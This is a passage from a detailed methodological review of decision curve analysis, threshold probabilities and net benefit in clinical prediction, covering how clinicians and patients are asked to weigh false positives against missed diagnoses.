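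*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows better practice. Its curve runs from 5% to 95%, but the paper fixed the range for interpretation beforehand at 5% to 30% and specifies the action as sending a sample for expert review or further tissue tests. It also translates the limits into ratios. A missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at 5%, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%, so a pathologist who finds either figure unreasonable can dispute it directly. The model was better than both defaults over most but not all of this range, so some users would still need to know their own threshold.

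These papers are individual examples, so they can't show how common each habit is. Still, the problem Capogrosso and Vickers found in 2019 clearly persists. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza and Jurman (2026) include choosing clinically meaningful thresholds among the reforms they want in medical AI.

### When patients have different thresholds

A range of thresholds can reflect doctors' uncertainty about which single threshold is right for all patients, or it can reflect real differences between patients. An ordinary decision curve handles the uncertainty well, but it can mislead when patients' thresholds differ.

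Kerr and colleagues construct a population of two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%. Two models have almost identical curves for the population as a whole:

| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| First group only, threshold 40% | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Whole population, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Second group only, threshold 60% | 0.140 | 0.191 |

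Model I is clearly better for the first group and Model II for the second, but the population curves don't show this. Reading different patients' results from different points on one curve works only if the model performs equally well for all of them, which may well be false when groups have different thresholds. Older men, for example, may have a higher threshold for surgery because they are more likely to suffer complications, and they probably also have a different distribution of risk. Kerr and colleagues recommend a separate curve for each group. They also warn individual patients against looking up their own threshold on a population's curve.

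### Averaging over thresholds

When two curves cross, choosing the model with the larger unweighted area under its curve treats all thresholds as equally common. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, proposed weighting each threshold by how many people hold it. In one of their simulations, where most people had low thresholds, the true total net benefit was about 3,014, while a calculation that treated all thresholds from 0 to 1 as equally common gave 1,692.

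Some researchers still use the unweighted area under the decision curve. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) computes it over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives a threshold of 90% the same importance as one of 10%. The penalty for a false positive at threshold t is t/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. To keep the area finite, the paper assumes that predicted risks are capped somewhere below 100%.

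Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) point out in *The continuous net benefit* that averaging net benefit across patients relies on a hidden assumption, even when we know how many patients hold each threshold. Because net benefit is measured in true positives, the average assumes that a true positive is worth the same to every patient, and that their thresholds differ only because false positives harm them to different degrees. One could equally well fix the harm of a false positive and let the benefit of a true positive vary. This choice doesn't affect which model is better at any single threshold, but it can change which model has the better average.

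The biopsy example shows how. Suppose half the men have a threshold of 5% and half a threshold of 10%, and that the test performs equally well in both groups. The averages are:

| | Use the test | Biopsy everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of finding a cancer fixed at 1 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Harm of a needless biopsy fixed at 1 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first row favours the test and the second favours biopsying everyone, although the thresholds and the test results are the same. In the first row, all the men gain equally from having a cancer found, but those with the lower threshold mind a biopsy less. In the second, a needless biopsy is equally bad for everyone, but the men with the lower threshold have about twice as much to gain from finding a cancer, perhaps because they are younger. The test misses cancers, so it looks worse when those men's results are given more weight. We can't determine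 from the thresholds alone which description is correct.

### The link with the Brier score

The same problem affects an older measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard and colleagues connect it to net benefit through the Brier curve, which plots a loss at each threshold:

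BC(t) = 2 × [(1 − t) × false negatives/n + t × false positives/n]

The area under this curve is the Brier score. To see the connection, note that the true positives are all the cases except the false negatives, so

net benefit = prevalence − false negatives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

Putting the last two terms over a common denominator gives

NB(t) = prevalence − BC(t)/(2(1 − t))

For the biopsy test at a 10% threshold, the Brier loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.060 + 0.1 × 0.090) = 0.126. The net benefit is then 0.1 − 0.126/1.8 = 0.030, as before. At a fixed threshold, prevalence and 2(1 − t) are the same for every model, so the model with the lowest Brier loss has the highest net benefit.

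Across thresholds, however, the factor 1 − t changes, and the two measures assign different costs to the same errors:

| Threshold | Net benefit: missed case | Net benefit: false positive | Brier loss: missed case | Brier loss: false positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In each row, both measures weight a missed case and a false positive in the same ratio. Net benefit fixes the weight of a missed case at 1, while Brier loss fixes the sum of the two weights at 2.

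Flores and colleagues think the Brier costs usually make more sense for averaging. In their model, an untreated disease costs 1, and treatment costs c whether or not the patient has the disease. A false positive therefore does harm c, a true positive brings a benefit of 1 − c, and the two always add up to 1. A man who dreads the side effects of prostate treatment has a high c, so he also gains less from having a cancer found. Net benefit gives a true positive the same value for him as for a man who doesn't mind the side effects.

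This is a good objection to averaging net benefit, but the alternative assumes that the burden of treatment is the same for people with and without the disease, a restriction Flores and colleagues acknowledge. That isn't true of the biopsy decision, where a man with cancer may go on to surgery or radiotherapy and a man without it usually has only the biopsy. Millard and colleagues conclude that neither set of costs is right in general. They expect higher thresholds for older men, who have fewer years of life to gain from a diagnosis and more complications to fear. The benefit therefore falls as the harm rises, as in the Brier costs, but their sum need not stay constant.

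Researchers also disagree about which thresholds to include. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* objects that the score gives weight to thresholds no clinician would hold. Flores and colleagues accept this and propose averaging only over a plausible interval of thresholds. Their formula raises every prediction below the interval to the lower limit and reduces every prediction above it to the upper limit. If the lower limit is 5%, predictions of 1% and 4% count the same, since nobody with a threshold in the interval would act on either.

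They tested this on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors can use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended treatment thresholds run from 1.66% to 3%, which implies accepting about 59 needless treatments per true positive at the low end and 32 at the high end. A machine-learning model adjusted for a 2% threshold had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. It had the best score over the recommended range alone, 0.000545 against 0.000662, and moderate changes to the limits didn't alter the ranking. Net benefit and Brier loss would give almost the same comparison because 1 − t hardly changes over such a narrow range. But fixing the harm of a false positive instead would give almost twice as much weight to decisions at the bottom of the range as at the top.

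Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues want researchers to state such weights openly. Their "continuous net benefit" weights each threshold by its importance, which is high only when both the benefit of a true positive and the harm of a false positive are large. Giving all thresholds equal importance ranks models by their likelihood, a standard criterion for fitting them to data. Weights of t(1 − t), which are largest at a threshold t of 50%, rank models in the same order as the Brier score.

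Choosing these weights requires more information than choosing a threshold, because someone must also judge how much is at stake at each threshold. In one example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues evaluated two cardiovascular models for guiding lifestyle advice and patient management. After talking to a clinician, they decided to ignore thresholds above 10% and give the rest more weight the closer they were to 10%.

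## How are clinicians asked for their thresholds, and how far can the answers be trusted?

The simplest way to learn a clinician's threshold is to ask for it, either as a risk ("at what risk would you act?") or as a number ("how many biopsies would you do to find one cancer?"). Some researchers instead calculate it indirectly, from ratings of regret or from decisions about imaginary patients. Two methods used on the same doctors have sometimes given thresholds that differ by a factor of ten or more.

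### Asking for a risk or a number of biopsies

The two direct questions are equivalent, since a doctor who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. The second question may be easier to answer because physicians tend to be uncomfortable giving numerical risks (Boland and Lehmann, 2010, *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*), and a count of biopsies doesn't require one. The interviewer has to make clear whether the count includes the biopsy that finds the cancer.

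In their 2016 paper, Vickers and colleagues show how an imaginary urologist might reason from such a question to a range. This urologist would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, but has more aggressive colleagues who might biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. Some older patients, or patients who dislike medical procedures, might wait until the risk reached 15%, and few would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, for two reasons. First, about 5% of 70-year-olds have high-grade cancer, and urologists don't biopsy nearly all 70-year-olds. Second, about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection.

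Neither reason is strong. The first takes the threshold from current practice, so a study that relied on it could never show that urologists do too few biopsies. The second compares two probabilities without comparing the harms. If infection were the only harm of a biopsy, and were exactly as bad as finding a cancer is good, the threshold would be 4%. If an infection were half as bad, the threshold would be 2%. Vickers and colleagues anticipate this criticism, saying that an investigator needs only a sense of which thresholds are reasonable and doesn't have to find the correct one. That is enough to choose a model that performs well over the whole range, but not to determine the harm-benefit ratio itself.

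Ranges chosen in this way also vary between papers. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, chose 10% to 40% for prostate biopsy after discussions with clinicians. Vickers also co-authored that paper. Its model predicted prostate cancer of any grade, while the 2016 range of 5% to 20% was for high-grade cancer. This may explain part of the difference, because finding a dangerous cancer does more good and so justifies a lower threshold. But *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* (2026), which also concerns clinically significant cancer, evaluates its model at 20%, 25% and 30%. Its lowest threshold, 20%, is the highest risk at which the imaginary urologist could picture many patients still refusing a biopsy.

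*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), which tests classifiers for opioid misuse, uses an even wider "clinically plausible range" of 5% to 50%. The exchange rate is 19 false positives per true positive at a threshold of 5% and 1 at 50%.

### Rating regret on two scales

Psychologists and health economists have older ways of measuring preferences. In a standard gamble, a person says what risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health, and in a time trade-off, how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Tsalatsanis and colleagues object that both take a long time, are hard to understand and can give biased answers. A rating scale is much easier, but a single scale can't capture a trade-off. They therefore use two scales and ask the physician, in effect:

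1. From 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most you could feel), how much would you regret withholding treatment that your patient turned out to need?
2. On the same scale, how much would you regret giving treatment that your patient turned out not to need?

They call the first the regret of omission and the second the regret of commission. The threshold is

t = 1/(1 + regret of omission/regret of commission)

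A physician who rates a failure to treat at 60 and a needless treatment at 30 considers the first twice as bad, so the threshold is t = 1/(1 + 2) = 33%. In a later paper on hospice care, *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (2011), Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues adapt the questions for terminally ill patients. In their example, a patient rates a missed referral at 50 and a needless one at 25. The threshold is again 33%, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two answers.

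Tsalatsanis and colleagues also prove that minimising expected regret leads to the same choices as maximising net benefit. They define regret as the utility of the outcome the better choice would have brought, minus the utility of the outcome that occurred. For a patient with the disease whom the doctor didn't treat, this difference is the benefit, B. For a patient without the disease whom the doctor did treat, it is the harm, H. Correct decisions cause no regret. If B is set to 1, H equals t/(1 − t), and the expected regret per patient is:

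- for treating no one, the prevalence
- for treating everyone, (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t)
- for following a model, false negatives/n + (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

The next step is to subtract the model's regret from the regret of treating no one. The prevalence minus false negatives/n is true positives/n, so the result is

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

This is the formula for net benefit. In the biopsy example, at a threshold of 10%, treating no one has an expected regret of 0.100, and using the test has an expected regret of 0.060 + 0.090/9 = 0.070. The difference of 0.030 is the net benefit calculated earlier.

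The proof works because regret is defined here as the same differences in utility that make up benefit and harm. It can't show that a physician's ratings of 60 and 30 measure those differences.

The paper gives the wrong threshold for physicians who feel no regret over unnecessary treatment. Their regret of commission is zero, so the ratio in the formula is undefined, and the paper concludes that the threshold is 100%, meaning that only certainty of disease would justify treatment. The correct threshold is 0%, which the equivalent formula t = H/(H + B) gives when H is zero. A threshold of 100% would be correct for a physician who feels no regret over failing to treat.

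With whole-number answers from 1 to 100, the scales also cap the exchange rate at 100, which corresponds to a threshold just under 1%. A doctor who would accept 999 needless treatments to give one needed treatment can't express this. The only way to exceed 100 is to answer zero to the second question, which implies accepting any number of needless treatments. The scales are also coarse near the cap. If the first answer is 100, changing the second from 1 to 2 halves the exchange rate from 100 to 50, and few people could say whether their regret was 1 or 2 out of 100.

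### The regret scales in use

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tried the scales on 41 physicians in an online survey. Each physician read six vignettes (short case descriptions), three about a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and three about a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. For each disease, one vignette was a base case, and in the other two the treatment's benefit was larger or smaller relative to its harm. In all three embolism vignettes, the patient had a 50% probability of a clot.

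The researchers gave the physicians figures from the medical literature for benefits and harms. Before the base case, they also told the physicians the calculated probability above which treatment was justified. They randomly assigned each physician's slider for the regret ratings to start at 0 or 100, in case the starting position influenced the answers.

| Vignette | Would treat | Median exchange rate from the scales | Lowest and highest |
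|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism, base case | 98% | 3.18 | 0.75 to 49.5 |
| Embolism, more benefit relative to harm | 100% | 5.26 | 0.66 to 100 |
| Embolism, less benefit relative to harm | 39% | 0.98 | 0.05 to 18.8 |
| Leukaemia, base case | 66% | 1.00 | 0 to 7.07 |
| Leukaemia, more benefit relative to harm | 88% | 1.94 | 0 to 22.5 |
| Leukaemia, less benefit relative to harm | 20% | 0.50 | 0 to 3.00 |

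As a group, the physicians behaved as the theory predicts. More of them chose treatment when it did more good relative to its harm, and their regret ratings moved in the same direction. In the third embolism vignette, the median exchange rate of 0.98 implies a threshold of about 50%, the same as the patient's risk, so the theory predicts that about half the physicians would choose treatment, and 39% did.

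Individual physicians' exchange rates in the embolism vignettes ranged from 0.05, which implies a threshold of 95%, to 100, which implies 1%. Even within a single vignette, where everyone had the same facts, the highest rate was at least 66 times the lowest. The scale stopped at 100, so the physician who gave that rate may have wanted to go higher.

Many physicians also departed from the calculated threshold, although the researchers had told them what it was. In all six vignettes, the share of physicians who agreed with the calculation was the same as the share who would treat, so the calculation must have favoured treatment every time. Yet the physicians decided against treatment in 78 of 246 decisions, including 33 of 41 in the last leukaemia vignette. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that these physicians were rejecting expected utility as a guide, not making arithmetical mistakes,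 and point out that 29 of the 41 said they were familiar with the principles of decision analysis. Alternatively, the physicians may have doubted the supplied figures or had harms in mind that the figures left out. Since the calculation never favoured withholding treatment, the study can't show whether physicians would have departed from it in that case too.

The thresholds derived from the physicians' own regret ratings matched 187 of their 246 decisions, or 76%. The calculated threshold favoured treatment in every case and matched 168, or 68%. The ratings therefore predicted what a physician would do only a little better than assuming that the physician would treat.

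A third model did better, with 208 matches (85%). It assumes that people decide through both fast intuition and slow deliberation, and it combines the regret ratings with the calculated threshold, so it uses more information than either of the other two.

Two of the published odds ratios for this comparison appear to be swapped. The dual-process model's reported odds ratio is 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.08) against the calculated threshold and 2.61 (1.11 to 2.77) against the regret model. An odds ratio normally lies at the geometric mean of its interval (the square root of the product of the two limits), which is 2.61 for the first interval and 1.75 for the second. The odds of a match were 208 to 38 for the dual-process model, 168 to 78 for the calculated threshold and 187 to 59 for the regret model, so the dual-process model's crude odds ratios are about 2.5 against the calculated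 threshold and 1.7 against the regret model. Its larger advantage was therefore over the calculated threshold.

### Stated and calculated thresholds for tuberculosis

Studies of tuberculosis allow a more direct check, because researchers asked the same people for a threshold and for the estimates needed to calculate one. The doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who seems to have lung tuberculosis but has no visible bacteria in a sputum sample. The test misses many cases, but the drugs can have serious side effects.

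In Rwanda, Basinga and colleagues (2007) asked 18 clinicians and 10 public health specialists for an intuitive threshold. They also asked how likely and how bad they thought the various harms of the disease and the treatment were. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. They obtained the intuitive threshold from two ratings on a 10-point scale, one for the harm of each error. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, compare the results:

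| Source of the threshold | Rwanda | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' intuition | 52.5% | 25% |
| Respondents' own estimates, including regret (and cost in Rwanda) | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Respondents' own estimates, without regret or cost | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Published data, without regret or cost | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The short scale probably explains part of the difference in South Asia. The median ratings were 9 for leaving a patient with tuberculosis untreated and 3 for treating a patient without it, and the median ratio was 3. The physicians' own estimates of death and illness implied a ratio of 33, which they could not have expressed on the scale. The largest finite ratio that whole numbers from 1 to 10 allow is 10 to 1, so no threshold above zero could be lower than about 9%. But the scale can't explain the Rwandan result, because those respondents stated their threshold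 directly and still gave a median of 52.5%.

Mistaken beliefs about the drugs don't explain the difference either. The South Asian physicians overestimated deaths from treatment, at 0.7% compared with 0.09% in published studies, which should have raised their thresholds. But the calculation that gave 2.9% already used their overestimate. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy arises when clinicians combine their estimates into a threshold.

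The intuitive answers could still be right, because a calculation includes only the harms that researchers ask about. De Rooij and colleagues mention the danger of overlooking another disease with similar symptoms, which a doctor might reasonably count as a harm of treating for tuberculosis. But to justify a threshold of 52.5%, the missing harms would have to be very large. That threshold implies a harm-benefit ratio of about 1.1, while 11.9%, the Rwandan figure that already includes cost and regret, implies about 0.14. A false positive would have to be about eight times as bad, relative to the benefit of treatment, as the respondents estimated.

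Some answers are implausible if taken literally. In Bangladesh, seven physicians rated the harm of needless treatment at zero, which implies treating everyone. Six rated the harm of leaving tuberculosis untreated at zero, which implies treating no one unless the disease is certain. It seems more likely that some of these physicians misunderstood the question.

### Listing the harms first

If doctors have harms in mind that researchers overlook, one remedy is to ask the doctors to list them. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried this with seven groups of postgraduate students, nearly all of them medically qualified. Each group worked through the following steps:

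1. List every harm of acting needlessly and every harm of failing to act.
2. Reword the list so that no two harms overlap.
3. Rate the importance of each harm and discuss the ratings.
4. Individually divide 100 points among the harms.

The threshold is the share of points a participant gives to the harms of acting needlessly. If they give 25 points to these harms and 75 to the harms of failing to act, the threshold is 25% and the exchange rate is 3.

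Four groups considered when to give the longer and possibly more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. In the first round, when they weighed the harms, their average thresholds were between 50% and 61%. Students also decided what to do for patients described in vignettes, and these decisions implied a threshold of only 36%. For isolating people with suspected COVID-19, the vignettes also gave a lower threshold than the weighing did. Participants were more willing to act for a particular patient than their own weighing of the harms implied.

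Two groups considered when to switch patients to a second-line HIV treatment. The first group's threshold was 24% and the second's was 46%. Harms of switching needlessly made up four of the 11 harms on the first group's list and seven of the 13 on the second's. People who divide points among items may give more to whichever side has more items, and these results are consistent with that. But two groups are too few to establish it, and the first met in person while the second met online. Anyone who uses the method could test for this bias by splitting one harm into two and checking whether the threshold changes.

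### Varying the risk at random

Researchers can infer thresholds from clinicians' decisions about vignettes, without asking them to name a number. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians online descriptions of patients with possible common illnesses. They randomly varied the probability of disease and asked whether the clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or diagnose it without further tests. From these choices, they estimated the probabilities at which clinicians switched from ruling out to testing (the test threshold) and from testing to treating (the treatment threshold).

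| Condition | Threshold | United States | Switzerland | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Test | 4.5% | 32% | <0.001 |
| Influenza | Treatment | 55% | 68% | 0.11 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Test | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.107 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Treatment | 76% | 58% | 0.005 |
| Pneumonia | Treatment | 48% | 64% | 0.076 |

Clinicians in both countries tested for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack) over a wider range of probabilities than for influenza, which makes sense because a mistake is more dangerous. But the answers to two of the five scenarios, deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg) and urinary tract infection, were hard to interpret. Ebell and colleagues suspect that these vignettes were badly worded. Randomly varying the risk doesn't fix this problem, because clinicians may still interpret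 the same vignette differently.

These thresholds can't be converted into harm-benefit ratios with t/(1 − t). That conversion applies to a choice between treating and not treating, and these clinicians could also order a test. De Rooij and colleagues give the formulas for this situation. If the test itself is harmless,

test threshold = (1 − specificity) × H/[(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

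treatment threshold = specificity × H/[specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

If the harm-benefit ratio is 1:9, the threshold for treating without a test is 10%. If a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is available, the doctor should test patients whose risk is between 1.2% and 50%, and treat without testing only above 50%. American clinicians' treatment threshold of 76% for acute coronary syndrome may therefore only reflect that they have a good test, so it doesn't show that they think needless treatment is worse than a missed heart attack.

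The same formulas help to interpret the difference between American and Swiss clinicians' thresholds for influenza. If the two groups had equally accurate, harmless tests and differed only in their harm-benefit ratios, the odds of their test and treatment thresholds would differ by the same factor. But the Swiss odds are ten times the American odds for the test threshold and only 1.7 times for the treatment threshold, so values alone are unlikely to account for the difference. Ebell and colleagues suggest differences between the two healthcare systems as an explanation, which could include the price and availability of tests.

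Thresholds can also vary widely among patients with the same disease, so a single threshold for tuberculosis would hide important differences. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study by Boyles and colleagues (2017), which used randomised vignettes about possible tuberculosis in people with HIV. For hospital inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the treatment threshold was 3.4% if the patient was unstable and 79.6% if the patient was stable. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, it was close to zero. Low thresholds make sense when delay could kill. But the figure for stable inpatients, read literally, means that one needless course of treatment does as much harm as about four needed courses do good. The high threshold might well reflect a choice to wait instead, because a stable patient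 can usually start treatment later.

Researchers can also infer thresholds from a clinician's recommendations when they know the risk in each case but the clinician doesn't see it. Boland and Lehmann asked glaucoma specialists how likely they would be to treat 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, and used a published formula to calculate each patient's five-year risk of glaucoma. They defined a doctor's threshold as the risk at which the doctor was as likely to treat as not. Among the 56 specialists they analysed, the average threshold was 23%, but the most common were between 10% and 20%, close to the 10% to 15% suggested by earlier decision analysis and expert opinion. Some specialists would treat nearly everyone and some almost no one. The method doesn't require doctors to estimate risk, which they do poorly, but a doctor's misjudgement of risk may look like a value judgement.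 For example, a doctor who underestimates every patient's risk will appear to have a high threshold.

### Do clinicians agree, and would they give the same answer again?

Clinicians' answers vary widely with all these methods, but not all of the variation comes from different views of how bad the harms are. In Sreeramareddy and colleagues' interviews, the median ratio from the 10-point scales was 8 in India, 2 in Pakistan and 1.4 in Bangladesh, which implies thresholds of about 11%, 33% and 42%. Physicians in the three countries also made different estimates of how often the drugs cause harm. A physician who thinks a treatment causes harm more often should have a higher threshold, even if they give each death the same weight as their colleagues do.

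In Rwanda, clinicians and public health specialists gave very different dollar figures but may have agreed more than those figures suggest. The clinicians' median estimate of the cost of treatment was $300, 15 times the specialists' $20, but they also put a higher value on a life, at $5,000 compared with $500. Both groups therefore valued a life at roughly 20 courses of treatment (17 for the clinicians and 25 for the specialists). Asking only about the cost of treatment would have hidden this similarity.

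Researchers disagree about what a threshold represents. Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, reviewed 95 articles on medical decision thresholds, excluding those that relied solely on expected utility. Regret theory was the most common framework, used in 24 articles. Another 16 used "hybrid" theories, a term the reviewers consider poorly defined, and 27 named no theory. Forty-four articles identified contextual or subjective influences on thresholds. A threshold from one of these studies may therefore reflect a doctor's circumstances or feelings as well as the harms to the patient. Tsalatsanis and colleagues, for example, supplement the threshold with "acceptable regret", the loss from a wrong decision that a doctor could tolerate.

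Few studies have asked the same clinicians twice. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* compares clinicians' thresholds before and after they learned the result of a patient's home test. The test threshold rose from 23.7% to 26.3% and the treatment threshold fell from 62.8% to 59.4%. These small changes suggest that new information altered the clinicians' estimates of risk without much affecting the risk at which they would act. But the thresholds are group averages, so individual clinicians could have changed theirs a good deal in opposite directions.

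Jacobs and colleagues had two groups weigh the harms twice. In the group of eight that considered drug-resistant tuberculosis, the average threshold fell from 60.7% to 51.8%, which raised the exchange rate from about 0.65 to 0.93. In the HIV group of 13, it fell from 45.6% to 41.5%. The method lets participants see the group's results before they weigh the harms again, so they may have changed their answers because their colleagues persuaded them, not because their first answers were unreliable.

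A longer interval would be a better test of stability. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, researchers sent experts the same questionnaire again four and a half months after the first session. It covered statistical correlations in young people with autism and other diagnoses, so it dealt with facts rather than harms. Three of the four experts replied. On the autism questions, the agreement between their old and new answers was 0.22, on a measure where 0.6 would be moderate. The confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 1.00, so a study of clinicians' thresholds would need far more than three people to measure how stable their answers are.

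## What ratios do patients and the public give, and do the answers make sense?

Patients undergo the needless tests and suffer the missed cancers, so it seems natural to ask them for the ratio. Most of the evidence comes from cancer screening. Clinicians' exchange rates for a biopsy or a course of drugs were mostly below 100, but patients and the public often say they would accept hundreds or thousands of false positives for one more cancer found or life saved.

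### Ten thousand false positives for one life

In *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2000) analysed postal questionnaires from 479 American women with no history of breast cancer. Asked how many false positives would be acceptable for each life saved by mammography, 63% of the women said 500 or more, and 37% said 10,000 or more. Schwartz and colleagues put the actual number between 30 and 200 false positives per life saved.

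Kerlikowske and Ernster objected that the questionnaire hadn't described the harms of a false positive. A woman who imagines a second X-ray may well give a higher number than one who imagines a biopsy and an anxious wait for the result. Schwartz and colleagues had a partial answer, because 76 of the women reported a biopsy that had found no cancer. Of these women, who knew what a false positive was like, 39% would still accept 10,000 or more false positives.

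Other answers in the survey suggest that many women didn't count a false positive as a harm. Ninety-two per cent believed that mammography could not harm a woman without breast cancer, as did 93% of those who had had a needless biopsy. Only 38% wanted to take false positives into account when deciding about screening. A woman who sees no harm in a false positive has no reason to prefer any other answer to 10,000.

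Mammography could not produce 10,000 false positives per life saved. The paper assumes that screening 1,000 women for 12 years saves two to six lives. At one mammogram a year, that is 12,000 mammograms, or 2,000 to 6,000 per life saved, which is fewer than 10,000 even if every one were a false positive. Schwartz and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the 37% meant that no number of false positives would put them off.

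### From choices to ratios

Health economists often prefer to infer a ratio from people's choices. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical options that differ in several attributes, such as the number of deaths and the number of false positives. Researchers vary the levels of these attributes from question to question and then estimate how much weight each one had in the choices. In the simplest model, the value of an option is

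V = a × deaths + b × false positives + (terms for the other attributes)

The weights a and b are both negative. Avoiding one death raises the value by as much as a/b extra false positives lower it. This gives the exchange rate, a/b extra false positives per death avoided, without asking respondents to state it.

Researchers who study the risks patients would accept from medical devices also use a simpler method, the threshold technique. Suppose they offer a patient an implant that helps 20 more people in every 100 than the existing treatment, but causes a serious complication in 2%. If the patient chooses the implant, the researchers raise the risk to 4%, then 8%, and keep raising it until the patient switches to the existing treatment. If the patient refuses the implant at 2%, the researchers lower the risk instead. A patient who switches at 5% considers one complication as bad as four successes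 are good, since 20/5 = 4. "Threshold" here means the largest risk of harm the patient will accept, not the threshold probability t.

The threshold technique gives a separate answer for each person, whereas a standard discrete choice model mainly describes a group. But the threshold technique covers only one trade-off at a time, and the first risk mentioned may influence the answer. If a patient accepts every risk on the list, the technique also can't show the highest risk they would accept.

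### 2,250 needless colonoscopies for one cancer

The most detailed attempt to measure an exchange rate for screening is a British study of bowel cancer, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013). The researchers recruited 75 patients over 55 who had hospital appointments for unrelated scans, and 50 professionals, including radiologists, surgeons, nurses and radiographers. Three patients didn't understand the task, which left 122 people. The researchers call it a discrete choice experiment, but it resembles the threshold technique because it fixed the benefit and varied only the number of false positives.

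Participants chose between two versions of CT colonography, a scan used to find cancers and polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A person with a positive scan has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. The "standard" scan had 85% sensitivity for cancer and 95% specificity. The "enhanced" scan had 95% sensitivity, and its specificity varied between questions from 95% down to 10%. Participants saw the results as 5,000 coloured marks, one for each person screened, and learned that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 in 500 cases.

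Each person's tipping point was the largest loss of specificity they would accept for the ten-point gain in sensitivity. The exchange rate follows from it:

exchange rate = [loss of specificity × (1 − prevalence)]/[gain in sensitivity × prevalence]

Of 5,000 people screened, about ten (0.2%) have bowel cancer, and the enhanced scan finds one more of these cancers than the standard scan. A 45-point loss of specificity causes about 2,250 more false positives, so the exchange rate is about 2,250 false positives per extra cancer found. A second set of questions was about polyps, which 25% of people have.

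| | Patients | Professionals | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tipping point, cancer | 85 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| False positives per extra cancer | 4,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Implied threshold probability | 0.024% | 0.080% | 0.044% |
| Median tipping point, polyps | 55 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| False positives per extra polyp, as published | 22 | 6 | 6 |

The polyp ratios are somewhat too high because the calculation treats all 5,000 people as free of polyps, although a quarter have them. The correct ratios are 16.5 for patients, 4.5 for professionals and 4.5 for the two groups combined. The same shortcut makes almost no difference to the cancer ratios.

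The patients' median of 4,250 was the highest rate offered, so their true median is at least that high. Boone and colleagues calculated the combined median of 2,250 by drawing equal numbers of patients and professionals, and a different mix would have given a different median.

The paper calls its results similar to those of Schwartz and colleagues, but it twice misreports their finding as 500 false positives per missed cancer, when their question was about lives saved. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a later paper from the same research group, repeats the mistake. The difference matters because finding a cancer earlier doesn't always save a life. If it saved a life in one case in ten, 500 false positives per life saved would be 50 per cancer found earlier.

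### Do the numbers fit together?

As published, the combined exchange rate for cancer is 375 times the rate for polyps. Participants could reasonably think a cancer much more important to find, since most polyps never become cancers. But their tipping points differed only by a factor of three, 45 points against 15. The other factor of 125 comes from prevalence, because polyps are 125 times as common as cancers. (With the corrected polyp figure, the ratios differ by a factor of about 499, of which prevalence contributes 166 and the tipping points still three.)

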